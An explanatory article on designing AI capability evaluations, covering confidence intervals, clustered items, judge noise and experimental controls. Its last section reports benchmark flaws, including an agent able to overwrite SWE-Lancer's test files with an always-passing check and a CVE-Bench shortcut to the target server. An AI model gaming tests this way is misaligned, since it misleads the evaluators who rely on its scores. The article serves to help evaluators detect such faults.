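# Designing and validating a probe of an AI capability: controls, confidence intervals, held-out data and calibrated scoring

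## What an evaluation probe is and how it produces a score

An evaluation probe is a test of one capability of an AI model. It consists of a set of questions, a procedure for putting them to the model, a method for marking the answers and an analysis that turns the marks into a published score. Developers use such scores when they decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to add. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle in which companies test, make fixes and test again before that decision. A capability probe measures only what a model can do, while other evaluations test for undesirable behaviour, such as lying, or review a company's safety procedures.

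In interpretability research, "probe" means a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. An evaluation probe instead examines the model's answers. The meaning of "evaluation" also varies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, uses it in its July 2026 guide, *Best Practice*, to mean a set of tests given to a model. Other writers call a single test a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the activity as a whole.

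DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the AI centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the size of a real probe. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated its 600 questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale ran roughly 30 leading models on the test and reported accuracy of about 50 per cent in general and 67 per cent for the best. A reader who sees only the score has to trust the many decisions behind it.

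### From a claim to a number

Designing a probe starts with a claim to check. The Network advises evaluators to decide first why they are testing, because every later choice depends on that purpose. It then advises them to define the capability precisely and state what the definition leaves out.

The following example and its numbers are invented. Suppose a team wants to test the claim that a language model can find mistakes in computer code. That claim is too broad to test all at once, so the team narrows it to whether the model can identify the faulty line in a short program that contains only one. This definition excludes repairing the fault and tracing faults that run through several files.

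The team then writes the items. An item is one question or task in a probe, and here each item is a short program with a known fault. The team collects 80 working programs and makes five items from each by planting a different fault in each copy, which gives 400 items. The five items from one program form a cluster, a group of items whose results are correlated because they share a source. A model that gets a program's purpose wrong will probably fail on several of its five versions. Four hundred items in 80 clusters therefore tend to provide less information than 400 unrelated items.

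Before testing starts, the team divides the items by source program, so that no program appears in more than one set. It uses 5 items (one program) for exploration and 295 (59 programs) for tuning, and holds out 100 (20 programs) for the reported result.

The protocol is the fixed procedure for presenting items to a model, including the prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts. In the example, the model sees the program with numbered lines, has no tool for running code and gets one attempt. Each choice affects what the score means. A model that can run the program may find the fault by trial and error, which is a different skill from reading code.

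A score depends on how many attempts the model gets and how the evaluators combine them. Suppose a model names the right line in 60 per cent of independent attempts at an item. If the evaluators average over attempts, the item's expected credit is 0.6. If they allow three attempts and give credit when at least one succeeds, a rule called pass@3, the expected credit is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. If they require at least two right answers out of three, it is about 0.65. The model is equally good at the item in all three cases, so if a report omits the rule, readers cannot compare its score with others.

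Some settings are easy to overlook. Providers can serve the same model with different context lengths (the amount of text it can take in at once) or with its weights stored at lower precision, and the Network warns that these differences may materially change its capabilities. Even at temperature zero, a setting that removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words, answers can change from run to run, partly because of how the provider batches requests.

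Evaluators rarely get the protocol right on the first try, so they adjust prompts, tools and settings to bring out what the model can do. This is called elicitation. In the example, the team's first prompt might lead the model to comment on coding style without naming a line. A clearer instruction fixes that, and the score on the tuning items jumps even though the model has not changed. Evaluators underestimate the model if they do too little elicitation, but they can also do too much and fit the prompt to quirks of the tuning items.

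Elicitation can also conflict with comparing models. The Network holds that evaluators should always mark different models' answers in the same way, but that how strictly they standardise the prompts depends on what they want to learn. A prompt that doesn't suit a model shows little about what the model could do with a better one.

Once the protocol is fixed, the team runs the model on the held-out items. The code and procedures for this make up the pipeline, which evaluators can reuse for other capabilities. The Network recommends doing small trial runs first, keeping complete logs, and recording the model version, the provider and the exact version of the code. It also urges evaluators to read transcripts, because an average score doesn't show whether the model refused some items, misread the instructions or took a shortcut, such as searching for the answers online.

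The scorer is the program, human or language model that marks the answers. A few lines of code could do the marking if the model replied only with a line number, but models tend to explain their answers in prose, and an answer such as "the loop stops one step too early" may be right without containing a number. The team therefore uses a second language model as the scorer and gives it the correct line and written marking criteria. This scorer marks 70 of the 100 held-out answers right, so the score is 70 per cent.

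The last steps are analysis and reporting. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests of AI systems on research tasks, recommends reporting the task and the intended claim, the inputs and the version of the data, the scoring, the sample, the unit over which the evaluators aggregate, and the conditions under which the result applies. For the fault-finding probe, this would mean reporting at least that the 100 items came from 20 programs, that the model had one attempt at each item, and that a language model did the marking.

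Published evaluations often fall short of this. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, cites a review of 24 benchmarks, 17 of which had no easy-to-run scripts for reproducing the original results. It also examines recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, from some of the largest companies. These cards gave very limited information on why the developers had chosen the tests they reported and whether they had run others without reporting them.

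Carro and colleagues propose pre-registration as the remedy, a practice long familiar in medicine. Evaluators write down their goals, design and plan before they collect results, and afterwards explain any departure from them. They can still change the plan, but they can no longer quietly choose whichever metric or comparison turned out most flattering.

### How a score misleads

Random error is the part of a score's error that would change if the team repeated the test with fresh items or fresh attempts. Another 100 faults from another 20 programs might have given 65 or 75 per cent by chance. Systematic error pushes the score in the same direction each time. Adding more items of the same kind reduces random error but not systematic error, so a very large probe with a built-in flaw produces a score that looks exact but is wrong.

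Having too few items is an obvious source of random error. With 100 held-out items in 20 clusters, a gap of two or three points between two models may be due to chance alone.

Leaked items usually inflate the score. If the model's training data contained the test items or close copies of them, which evaluators call contamination, the model may recall the answer instead of working out what the code does. Institutions already build tests with this in mind. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that a key aim with DualChem was to use data that models had never seen. In July 2026 NIST launched a program that tests models on blind datasets in a closed environment. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that this is intended to keep the test data out of training.

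A faulty scorer can push the result up or down. Suppose the model correctly identified 65 of the 100 faulty lines, and the scorer accepted all 65 right answers but also one in seven of the 35 wrong ones. The score would be 70 per cent instead of 65. With ten thousand items and the same scorer, it would still be about 70 per cent.

Finally, a probe may test the wrong thing, which is called a failure of construct validity. A planted fault can differ in style from the surrounding code, and a model might find it by style alone. A score of 70 per cent would then be poor evidence that the model can find the mistakes programmers actually make, even if the items were new to it and the marking was perfect. NIST has observed that claims about AI capabilities often do not match what the benchmark behind them measures. Even a sound test's results may not apply in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood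 Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure evaluators can learn much from the results beyond the settings they tested.

### The main guidance

Official guidance on this work is recent, and much of it is provisional. NIST released the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. By early December, it had apparently not published a final version. The draft covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and AI agents, and is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or assess AI systems. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts, which cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. NIST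 describes the practices as preliminary, and asked readers which were already established and which were only emerging.

The Network's document builds on that draft. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and reached what NIST calls a preliminary consensus on automated evaluation in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The full guide followed in July, at the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guide is the Network's first, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

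The guide is for third-party evaluators and goes further than NIST's draft, particularly on elicitation. The Network assumes that evaluators will use existing tests, and it excludes both building new evaluations and interpreting results. It also leaves out several types of evaluation, including tests of AI agents and adversarial testing of safeguards. The guide still touches on interpretation, since it tells evaluators to report uncertainty, for example with standard errors or confidence intervals. But the team in the example would find plenty in it about running the model and very little about how to write 400 good items or what to conclude from a score of 70 per cent.

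NIST AI 200-2 has a broader subject, the real-world impact of AI systems ranging from statistical machine learning to agents. NIST published the draft on 7 August 2026, and comments closed on 6 October. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) outlines the method. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation works through four stages to design an assessment that fits its own goals. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. A probe of one capability could presumably be one part of such an assessment.

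NIST has since opened a further draft for comment, which it announced on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help that an AI system gives a person with a task. The Network's guide leaves out uplift studies, among other topics.

The Network treats as an open question which practices evaluators should prioritise when money and staff are short. Specialists give at least five different answers. The first group regards the score as an estimate from a sample and will not interpret it without a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95 per cent. The second treats an evaluation as an experiment, which needs control conditions, such as runs whose result is known in advance, before anyone can say what produced the score. The third trusts only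 results on items that were absent from the model's training data and that nobody used while tuning the protocol. The fourth wants to measure the scorer's errors against trusted labels first, because every later calculation depends on the scores it assigns. The fifth wants good reason to think that the probe measures the capability named in the claim before working on precision.

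## The view that a score is an estimate and needs a confidence interval

The fault-finding probe scored 70 per cent on 100 held-out items. On this view, that figure means little without a confidence interval, which evaluators rarely add. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16 per cent reported any statistics.

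Later writers build on or dispute the case that Evan Miller of Anthropic made in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller argues that people who read a score usually want to know about a skill, not about the particular questions on the test. He therefore treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, hypothetical population of questions that the evaluator could have used. The evaluator wants to know the model's average score over that population, and the test score is an estimate of it. An evaluator who accepts this can treat a test of a language model as an ordinary experiment and apply standard sampling statistics to it.

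### From 100 items to a range

Suppose the model would answer a fraction p of the items in the whole population correctly. Its score on one randomly drawn item is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the variance of that score is p(1 − p). Variances of independent quantities add, and dividing a total by n divides its variance by n², so the average score over n independent items has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the average score and p if the team repeatedly drew n new items.

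The team doesn't know p, so it uses the observed score instead. This gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws roughly follows a normal distribution, in which 95 per cent of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore 70 plus or minus 9.0 points, or 61.0 to 79.0 per cent.

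This formula uses the observed score as if it were the true p, although the noise depends on the true p. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this substitution. It contains every value of p for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from that same p. The team finds the endpoints by solving (0.70 − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/100 for p, which gives 60.4 and 78.1 per cent. The interval is no longer symmetrical around 70 because its centre is slightly closer to 50, and it can never extend below 0 or above 100.

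Readers can also misjudge an interval because of how a developer draws it. Many charts show bars of one standard error on either side of the score. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) points out that such a bar captures the true value only about 68 per cent of the time, although readers tend to assume it is close to certain to do so. For the fault-finding probe, the bar would run from 65.4 to 74.6, half the width of the 95 per cent interval. Some developers publish bars without stating what they represent.

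### Items that come in groups

Both ranges so far assume that the 100 items are independent, but the items form 20 clusters of five, one for each source program. With clusters of equal size, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error then grows by a factor of √2.2, to 6.8 points, and the margin grows from 9.0 to 13.3 points. The 100 items carry about as much information as 45 independent ones.

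In practice the team could calculate the standard error from the scores themselves, without assuming a correlation. For every pair of items in the same cluster, Miller's formula multiplies their deviations from the average score, divides the product by n², and adds the result to the ordinary variance. These products are mostly positive when items in a cluster succeed and fail together, which increases the standard error, and they roughly cancel when the items are unrelated.

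The correction can be large. Miller computed standard errors with and without it for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which has many questions about each of several hundred passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so an uncorrected confidence interval would be about a third as wide as it should be. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and rose by a tenth on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

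### Comparing two models

Most scores matter because of a comparison. Suppose a second model gets 60 of the same 100 items right. If the team treats the two results as independent, it adds their variances, and the difference is 10 points plus or minus 13.1. That range includes zero, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

That calculation doesn't use the fact that both models answered the same items. Suppose both were right on 56 items and both wrong on 26, while the first model alone was right on 14 and the second alone on 4. Only the 18 items on which they differ bear on the comparison. A paired comparison takes the difference on each item and calculates the standard error of those differences. Here it shrinks the margin to 8.1 points, giving a range from 1.9 to 18.1. Pairing helps whenever two models tend to get the same items wrong, which Miller expects even of unrelated models, and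 he calls the gain "free". By his formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference if the two models' item scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

Clustering also affects the margin of error for differences. If the differences were as strongly correlated within programs as the scores are, the margin would rise to 12.0 points and the confidence interval would again include zero. That wouldn't show that the models are equally good. To show that, the team would need an equivalence test, with the largest gap that counts as no difference set in advance.

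Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. If all nine were equally good, tests with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would still find 1.8 false differences on average. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, used Holm's correction to reanalyse a table of nine models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. The correction sorts the 36 results by strength of evidence, then tests the strongest against a threshold of 5 per cent divided by 36, the next against 5 per cent divided by 35, and so on. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not statistically significant after the correction. A rough calculation suggests that all three would have been significant without it.

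Chandrahas could not pair the answers to individual questions because they were not public, and he notes that a paired analysis could only have found fewer failures. Holm's method is also stricter than necessary when the comparisons share items and models. For small tests with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the correlation between comparisons.

### Noise from items and noise from answers

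The variance of a score has two parts. One comes from the choice of items, some of which are harder than others, and the other comes from the model answering the same item differently on different attempts. If the team averages K attempts at every item, the second part shrinks by a factor of K and the first doesn't change.

Miller gives an example in which item difficulty is spread evenly, so that the model's chance of success on an item is as likely to be 10 per cent as 50 or 90. Answer noise then makes up two thirds of the variance. A second attempt at each item removes a third of the total variance and four attempts remove half, but no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds. The team also has to average the attempts for each item before it calculates the standard error. Counting 100 items with ten attempts each as 1,000 independent results would make the interval far too narrow.

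Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to remove answer noise with less compute, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. In one of his examples, a model that chose the right answer 60 per cent of the time always chooses it at temperature zero, and one that chose it 40 per cent of the time never does. Scores on individual items move to the extremes, and the variance between items triples.

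Miller gave the formulas but did not measure how large the two parts, item noise and answer noise, are in practice. Sida Wang, a researcher at Meta, did so in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many public tests and split the noise for each pair. In paired comparisons, the answer noise was usually larger. Models trained on similar data by similar methods do poorly on the same items, so most of the item noise cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, but the answer noise adds up because it is independent in the two models.

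Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the gap between two typical models with accuracy near 50 per cent must reach 11 points to be significant if the evaluator takes one answer per problem and ignores the pairing. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In an experiment with two versions of a model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints increased the gap from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

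The measurements also support Miller's warning about temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but answer noise dominated at 0.8 and item noise at 0.2. Lowering the temperature had replaced answer noise, which averaging can reduce, with item noise, which it can't.

Wang also found that in a paired comparison with one answer per item, the standard error of the difference between two models is close to the standard error of one model's score. Item difficulty is typically spread so that each model has an answer variance of about p(1 − p)/2. Two models together therefore have about p(1 − p), the same as the total variance of a single score. For the fault-finding probe, the standard error would be about 4.6 points, so a gap of less than 9 points would not be significant. Readers can apply this rule to published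 scores without the item-level results. The rule has limits because all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness and he did not correct for clusters.

An evaluator can turn the same quantities into a calculation before the test, called a power analysis. Miller gives the number of independent items needed to detect a gap δ between two models:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K + σ²(B)/K) / δ²

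Here ω² is the variance between items of the true difference between the models, and σ²(A) and σ²(B) are the answer noise of each model. The constant 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. With no answer noise and ω² equal to 1/9, detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 items, so Miller suggests at least 1,000 for a new test. With 198 items, answer noise of 1/6 per model and one attempt per item, the smallest gap a test can reliably detect is about 13.2 points, and ten attempts per item reduce this to 7.5. On the same assumptions, a probe with 100 items could detect a gap of about 19 points with one attempt per item and 11 with ten, even before allowing for clusters. Such a probe can separate a strong model from a weak one but not two models of similar ability.

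### The dispute over small samples

The central limit theorem describes what happens as a sample grows, but it does not specify how large a sample must be. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) agrees with Miller that scores need error bars and accepts his formulas for tests with thousands of items, but rejects them for tests with fewer than a few hundred. Small tests are common because expert-written items are expensive. An edition of the AIME mathematics competition, for example, has 15 problems.

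The failure is plain at extreme scores. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains after 20 items. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 83.9 to 100 per cent.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true accuracies to find out how often less extreme intervals fail. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They then measured each interval type's coverage, meaning how often it contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, the standard 95 per cent interval had 92.5 per cent coverage. The bootstrap, which estimates noise by repeatedly resampling the test items, also fell short. The Wilson interval's coverage was close to its target at every size.

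Accurate intervals were harder to get with clustered or paired data. In the clustered simulations, the corrected standard errors that Miller recommends still gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. The fault-finding probe has this problem because its correction uses only 20 programs. A common remedy is to replace the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one, 2.09 for 20 clusters, which would widen the margin of error from 13.3 to 14.2 points.

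Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals in such cases. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what is known about the accuracy before the test, and updates it with the results. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones give a Beta(71, 31) distribution. The middle 95 per cent of this distribution runs from about 60.4 to 78.1 per cent, almost the same as the Wilson interval. This range is called a credible interval. Given the prior, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true accuracy lies inside it, which is what people often wrongly take a confidence interval to mean.

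The approach extends to clustered items if the evaluator treats the variation in accuracy between clusters as another unknown and averages over its plausible values. To compare two models, the evaluator draws many pairs of accuracies from the updated distributions and counts how often the first is higher. With 70 and 60 right answers, and without using the pairing, this gives a probability of about 93 per cent that the first model is better, which a confidence interval cannot provide.

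The usual objection to the Bayesian method is that someone has to choose the prior. That choice also affects how much the simulations prove. In their main experiments, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that their Bayesian method uses as its prior, which guarantees that the intervals have the right average coverage. They also tested the method with mismatched priors and report that its coverage was generally at least as high as that of the standard intervals.

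Later simulations by Arawjo support half of their advice. They covered tests of 15 to 100 items, with deliberately awkward score distributions and samples of real benchmark results. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for single scores and warns against the bootstrap, which was overconfident nearly everywhere. For comparing two models on the same items, however, an older non-Bayesian method by Bonett and Price had higher worst-case coverage and controlled false alarms better than the paired Bayesian method. It adds one imaginary item to each of the two kinds of disagreement between the models before calculating the interval. In the example above, it would change the interval for the 10-point gap from 1.9–18.1 to 1.4–18.2.

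For a score of 70 per cent on 100 items, the choice of method moves the ends of the confidence interval by about one point, while the correction for clusters moves them by more than four. The choice of method matters much more for a test with 20 items, or for a dangerous capability on which a model scores close to zero.

### These items or all items of the kind

All these intervals assume a hypothetical population, and a reader may reasonably ask whether it matters. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all potential items similar to those. An evaluator who reports a single percentage may mean either.

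Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different intervals. If the model in the example always gave the same answer to the same item, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 70 per cent, with no uncertainty from sampling, but the margin for its generalized accuracy would still be 13.3 points. According to NIST's *New Report*, the ordinary interval around an average is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy, where more attempts per item can narrow it. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

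Keller and colleagues also propose a more efficient way to estimate generalized accuracy, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the odds that an AI model gets an item right depend on the AI model's ability and the item's difficulty, and the difficulties come from a common distribution. Evaluators fit this to the results of all the AI models at once, so that each one's answers help estimate how hard the items are. The method needs more assumptions about the data than a plain average, but it offers ways to check some of them.

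They tried it on 22 leading language models and three tests: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but the intervals were narrower. The fitted difficulties had little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels, so either models and people find different questions hard or the labels are wrong.

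The same method separates differences between items from inconsistency across attempts at the same item. A group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent across attempts on the table problems, but their success varied more from problem to problem. Extra attempts at each item would therefore improve the estimate more on the logic task, and extra items would improve it more on the table task.

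NIST lets the evaluator choose between the two accuracies and asks only that the report state the choice. Wang is stricter and considers a fixed set of items the right target only when those items matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions or a list of important unsolved problems. His position seems sound for claims about a capability. The probe in the example tests such a claim, because the particular 100 faults it uses don't matter in themselves.

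Published confidence intervals often measure only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that OpenAI calculates the intervals in its system cards by resampling the attempts at each problem, and that OpenAI warns this can make them too narrow. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks, also includes only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. Its intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the software that gives an agent its prompts and tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

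The wider interval is correct only if the items resemble a random sample from the population, and few evaluators draw items at random. The team took the 80 programs it could find. Its interval accounts for the chance variation from drawing these programs from a population of similar ones, but it can't show whether that population resembles the code that programmers write at work.

### Noise from the judge and the prompt

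The team also used only one prompt, and only one language model to score the results. Another reasonable prompt or another scorer might have produced a different score, and none of the intervals so far accounts for that. Solomon Messing of New York University and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, calls his framework for including these sources of uncertainty "total evaluation error".

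The design comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests with human raters. The evaluator runs the same items through several prompts and several judges, meaning language models that act as scorers, and repeats some of the calls. A statistical model then splits the variation in the results into parts for the items, the prompts, the judges, the combinations of these and the remaining random noise. With N items, V prompts, M judges and R repeats, the main parts of the variance of the average score are:

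item variance/N + prompt variance/V + judge variance/M + (item × judge variance)/(N × M) + repeat noise/(N × V × M × R)

The full version has further terms for temperature and for other combinations. An ordinary standard error comes from the spread of scores across items under one prompt and one judge, so it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The prompt and judge terms do not contain N, so adding items leaves them unchanged while the interval narrows around the average for one arbitrary setup.

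Suppose, hypothetically, that the choice of prompt and judge shifts the score with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 100 independent items and a score of 70 per cent, the ordinary standard error is 4.6 points and the full one, which includes this variation, is 5.5. An ordinary 95 per cent interval therefore has about 90 per cent coverage. With 2,000 items, the score is more accurate but the interval is much less reliable, because the ordinary standard error falls to 1.0 points while the full one falls only to 3.2, which reduces coverage to about 47 per cent.

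Messing found a milder form of the same pattern in real data. He took 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and had three judges score each match under five prompt wordings. The target was the average over all 15 combinations. Intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage at 100 matches, but their coverage fell to 78 per cent by 2,000 matches. Intervals from the full framework stayed at or above 95 per cent. At large sample sizes they were somewhat too wide for this target, because they also allow for judges and prompts outside the panel.

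In two other applications, safety ratings and the political leaning of texts, the ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones. The corrected margins were therefore about 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide as those an evaluator would normally have published.

The safety application used 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark by MLCommons, which also paid Messing's salary for the work. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average score, and another 16.7 per cent came from judges disagreeing about particular responses. Prompt wording on its own contributed less than half a per cent. Most responses were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed about the few borderline ones. Using three prompts and three judges would cost nine times as much as the original design and cut the standard error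 by 49 per cent. Using five prompts and eight repeats with the same judges would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only a further 5 per cent.

These shares do not carry over to other tests. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, items accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance and prompts for 2.7 per cent. The latter figure excludes a fifth prompt that did not ask for a letter answer, so many responses were cut off. If Messing had scored those responses as wrong, the prompts' share would have risen to 70 per cent. The result of such an analysis therefore depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator accepts as fair versions of the same test.

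For that reason Messing recommends a small pilot with the judges and prompts that the evaluator might use. The evaluator can use the pilot to estimate each part of the variance, then calculate an interval for the current design and project the standard error for any other combination of items, prompts, judges and repeats. In simulations under the framework's standard assumptions, the projections always identified the most helpful change. In one of his applications, a pilot one-eighth the size of the full run led to the same broad advice.

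Averaging over prompts and judges also makes it harder for developers to exploit noise. If a developer submits many variants of a model and publishes only the best result, that result is partly due to luck. Using Arena matches, Messing estimates that choosing the best of 27 variants would add 56 points to a model's Elo rating if one judge scored them with one prompt, but only 32 points with three judges and five prompts. He chose 27 because Meta tested that many private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch.

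A pilot can't reveal much about judges or prompts that it leaves out, and three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges in general differ. Messing's model also has no term for a judge that favours one model's answers. He advises evaluators to use the framework as a diagnostic tool and not as a mechanical rule. Disagreement between judges also doesn't show which of them is right. If all three accept the same wrong answers, their scores agree and the interval is narrow, but the score is still too high. An evaluator therefore needs trusted labels to measure and correct the scorer's errors.

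## The view that an evaluation is an experiment and needs controls

Every interval described so far assumes that the test ran as the team intended. Suppose the team accidentally left the faulty line's number in each file's name, and the model used it to get 95 of the 100 items right. The margin of error would be only 4.3 points, even though the model had not read any code. A confidence interval describes how much the result would vary if the team repeated the procedure, so it can't show that the procedure is broken.

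A control can reveal that the file names leak the answers. A control is a run whose result the evaluator knows or predicts in advance, or a comparison run that differs from the main run in one respect. Here the team could give the model the file name and no code. If the programs have about 20 lines each, guessing should give about 5 per cent, so a score near 95 would expose the leak, and ten items would be enough to see it. People who hold this view want to know how a model without the capability would score, and how one that certainly has it would score, before they ask how precise the score is.

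### Scoring points without the capability

A partial-input control is a run that withholds the information the capability is supposed to need. In the example, the team removes the code and tells the model only what each program does and how many lines it has. The model still names the right line in 15 of the 100 items. This is better than guessing, perhaps because a program that searches a list tends to go wrong where the loop ends, and the model can estimate which line that is. Reading the code therefore accounts for 55 of the 70 points.

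The subtraction measures what the model gains from having the code. The model may well have read the code on the other 15 items too, but the team can't tell from those items whether it did. If all 15 are among the 70 it got right, the team could also drop them and report 55 out of the remaining 85, or 65 per cent. The difference has its own margin of error, which in that case is 9.8 points before any correction for clusters.

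When the test subject is an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out a task, the simplest control is a program that does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried this on τ-bench, a test in which an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking, apply the rules and refuse. The scorer mainly compares the final state of the database with the correct one, which for an impossible request is an unchanged database. The program that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model, passed 35 per cent.

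The do-nothing program scores the same 38 per cent however many attempts the evaluator allows and however the evaluator combines them, so its result is perfectly consistent across repeated runs. It passed only 6 per cent of the shop tasks, so the same flaw mattered much less there.

The GPT-4o agent probably passed many tasks that require a change to the database, all of which the do-nothing program fails, and probably lost points on impossible requests by making changes it should have refused. The overall score combines these results, so it would be wrong to conclude from it that the agent was worse than useless. An evaluator could separate the two by reporting the tasks that the do-nothing program passes apart from the rest, and could require an explicit refusal on the impossible requests.

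Other trivial strategies expose other faults. Some τ-bench tasks require particular text in the reply, and the scorer only checks that the text appears somewhere. A program that printed the whole database passed 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the shop tasks. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from paid software jobs, the agent could overwrite the test files used for marking. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that replaced these tests with a check that always succeeds would score 100 per cent without doing any of the jobs. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, compared programs on random inputs, but for some functions these inputs hardly affected the correct output. For instance, if the inputs all lie between 0 and 1, a function that subtracts 2 and replaces negative numbers with zero always returns zero, so a program that ignores its input and returns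 zero would pass.

These controls take almost no compute, since a program that does nothing makes no calls to a model, yet evaluators rarely report them. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks. Six came with results for people or another non-AI baseline, but only one, GAIA, included anything comparable to a trivial agent, which was a search engine. The assessments describe the benchmarks as of 2025, and their developers may have fixed some of the faults since.

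### Checking that a right answer passes

A probe can also reject good work. A positive control has a known effect that a working probe must detect. For the fault-finding probe, the team could submit the 100 correct line numbers, some of them in the kind of prose that models write, and check that the scorer accepts them all. For agent tests, Zhu and colleagues recommend an oracle solver, a program that carries out a known correct solution to every task. If the solver fails a task, the task or its scorer is broken.

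OSWorld, a test of computer use, had no such solver. Its tasks relied on live websites, and 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section stopped working when the sites changed their layout and addresses. According to Zhu and colleagues, this lowered the best open-source agent's measured performance in that section by 28 percentage points. Rerunning correct solutions before each evaluation would have revealed the broken tasks.

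Controls of this kind can also show that a probe is too easy. While revising CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications, Zhu and colleagues ran mock solutions and noticed that one type of attack nearly always seemed to succeed. Agents could directly access a server that they were supposed to reach only through the application they were attacking. After the team blocked direct access, success rates fell by 10 per cent.

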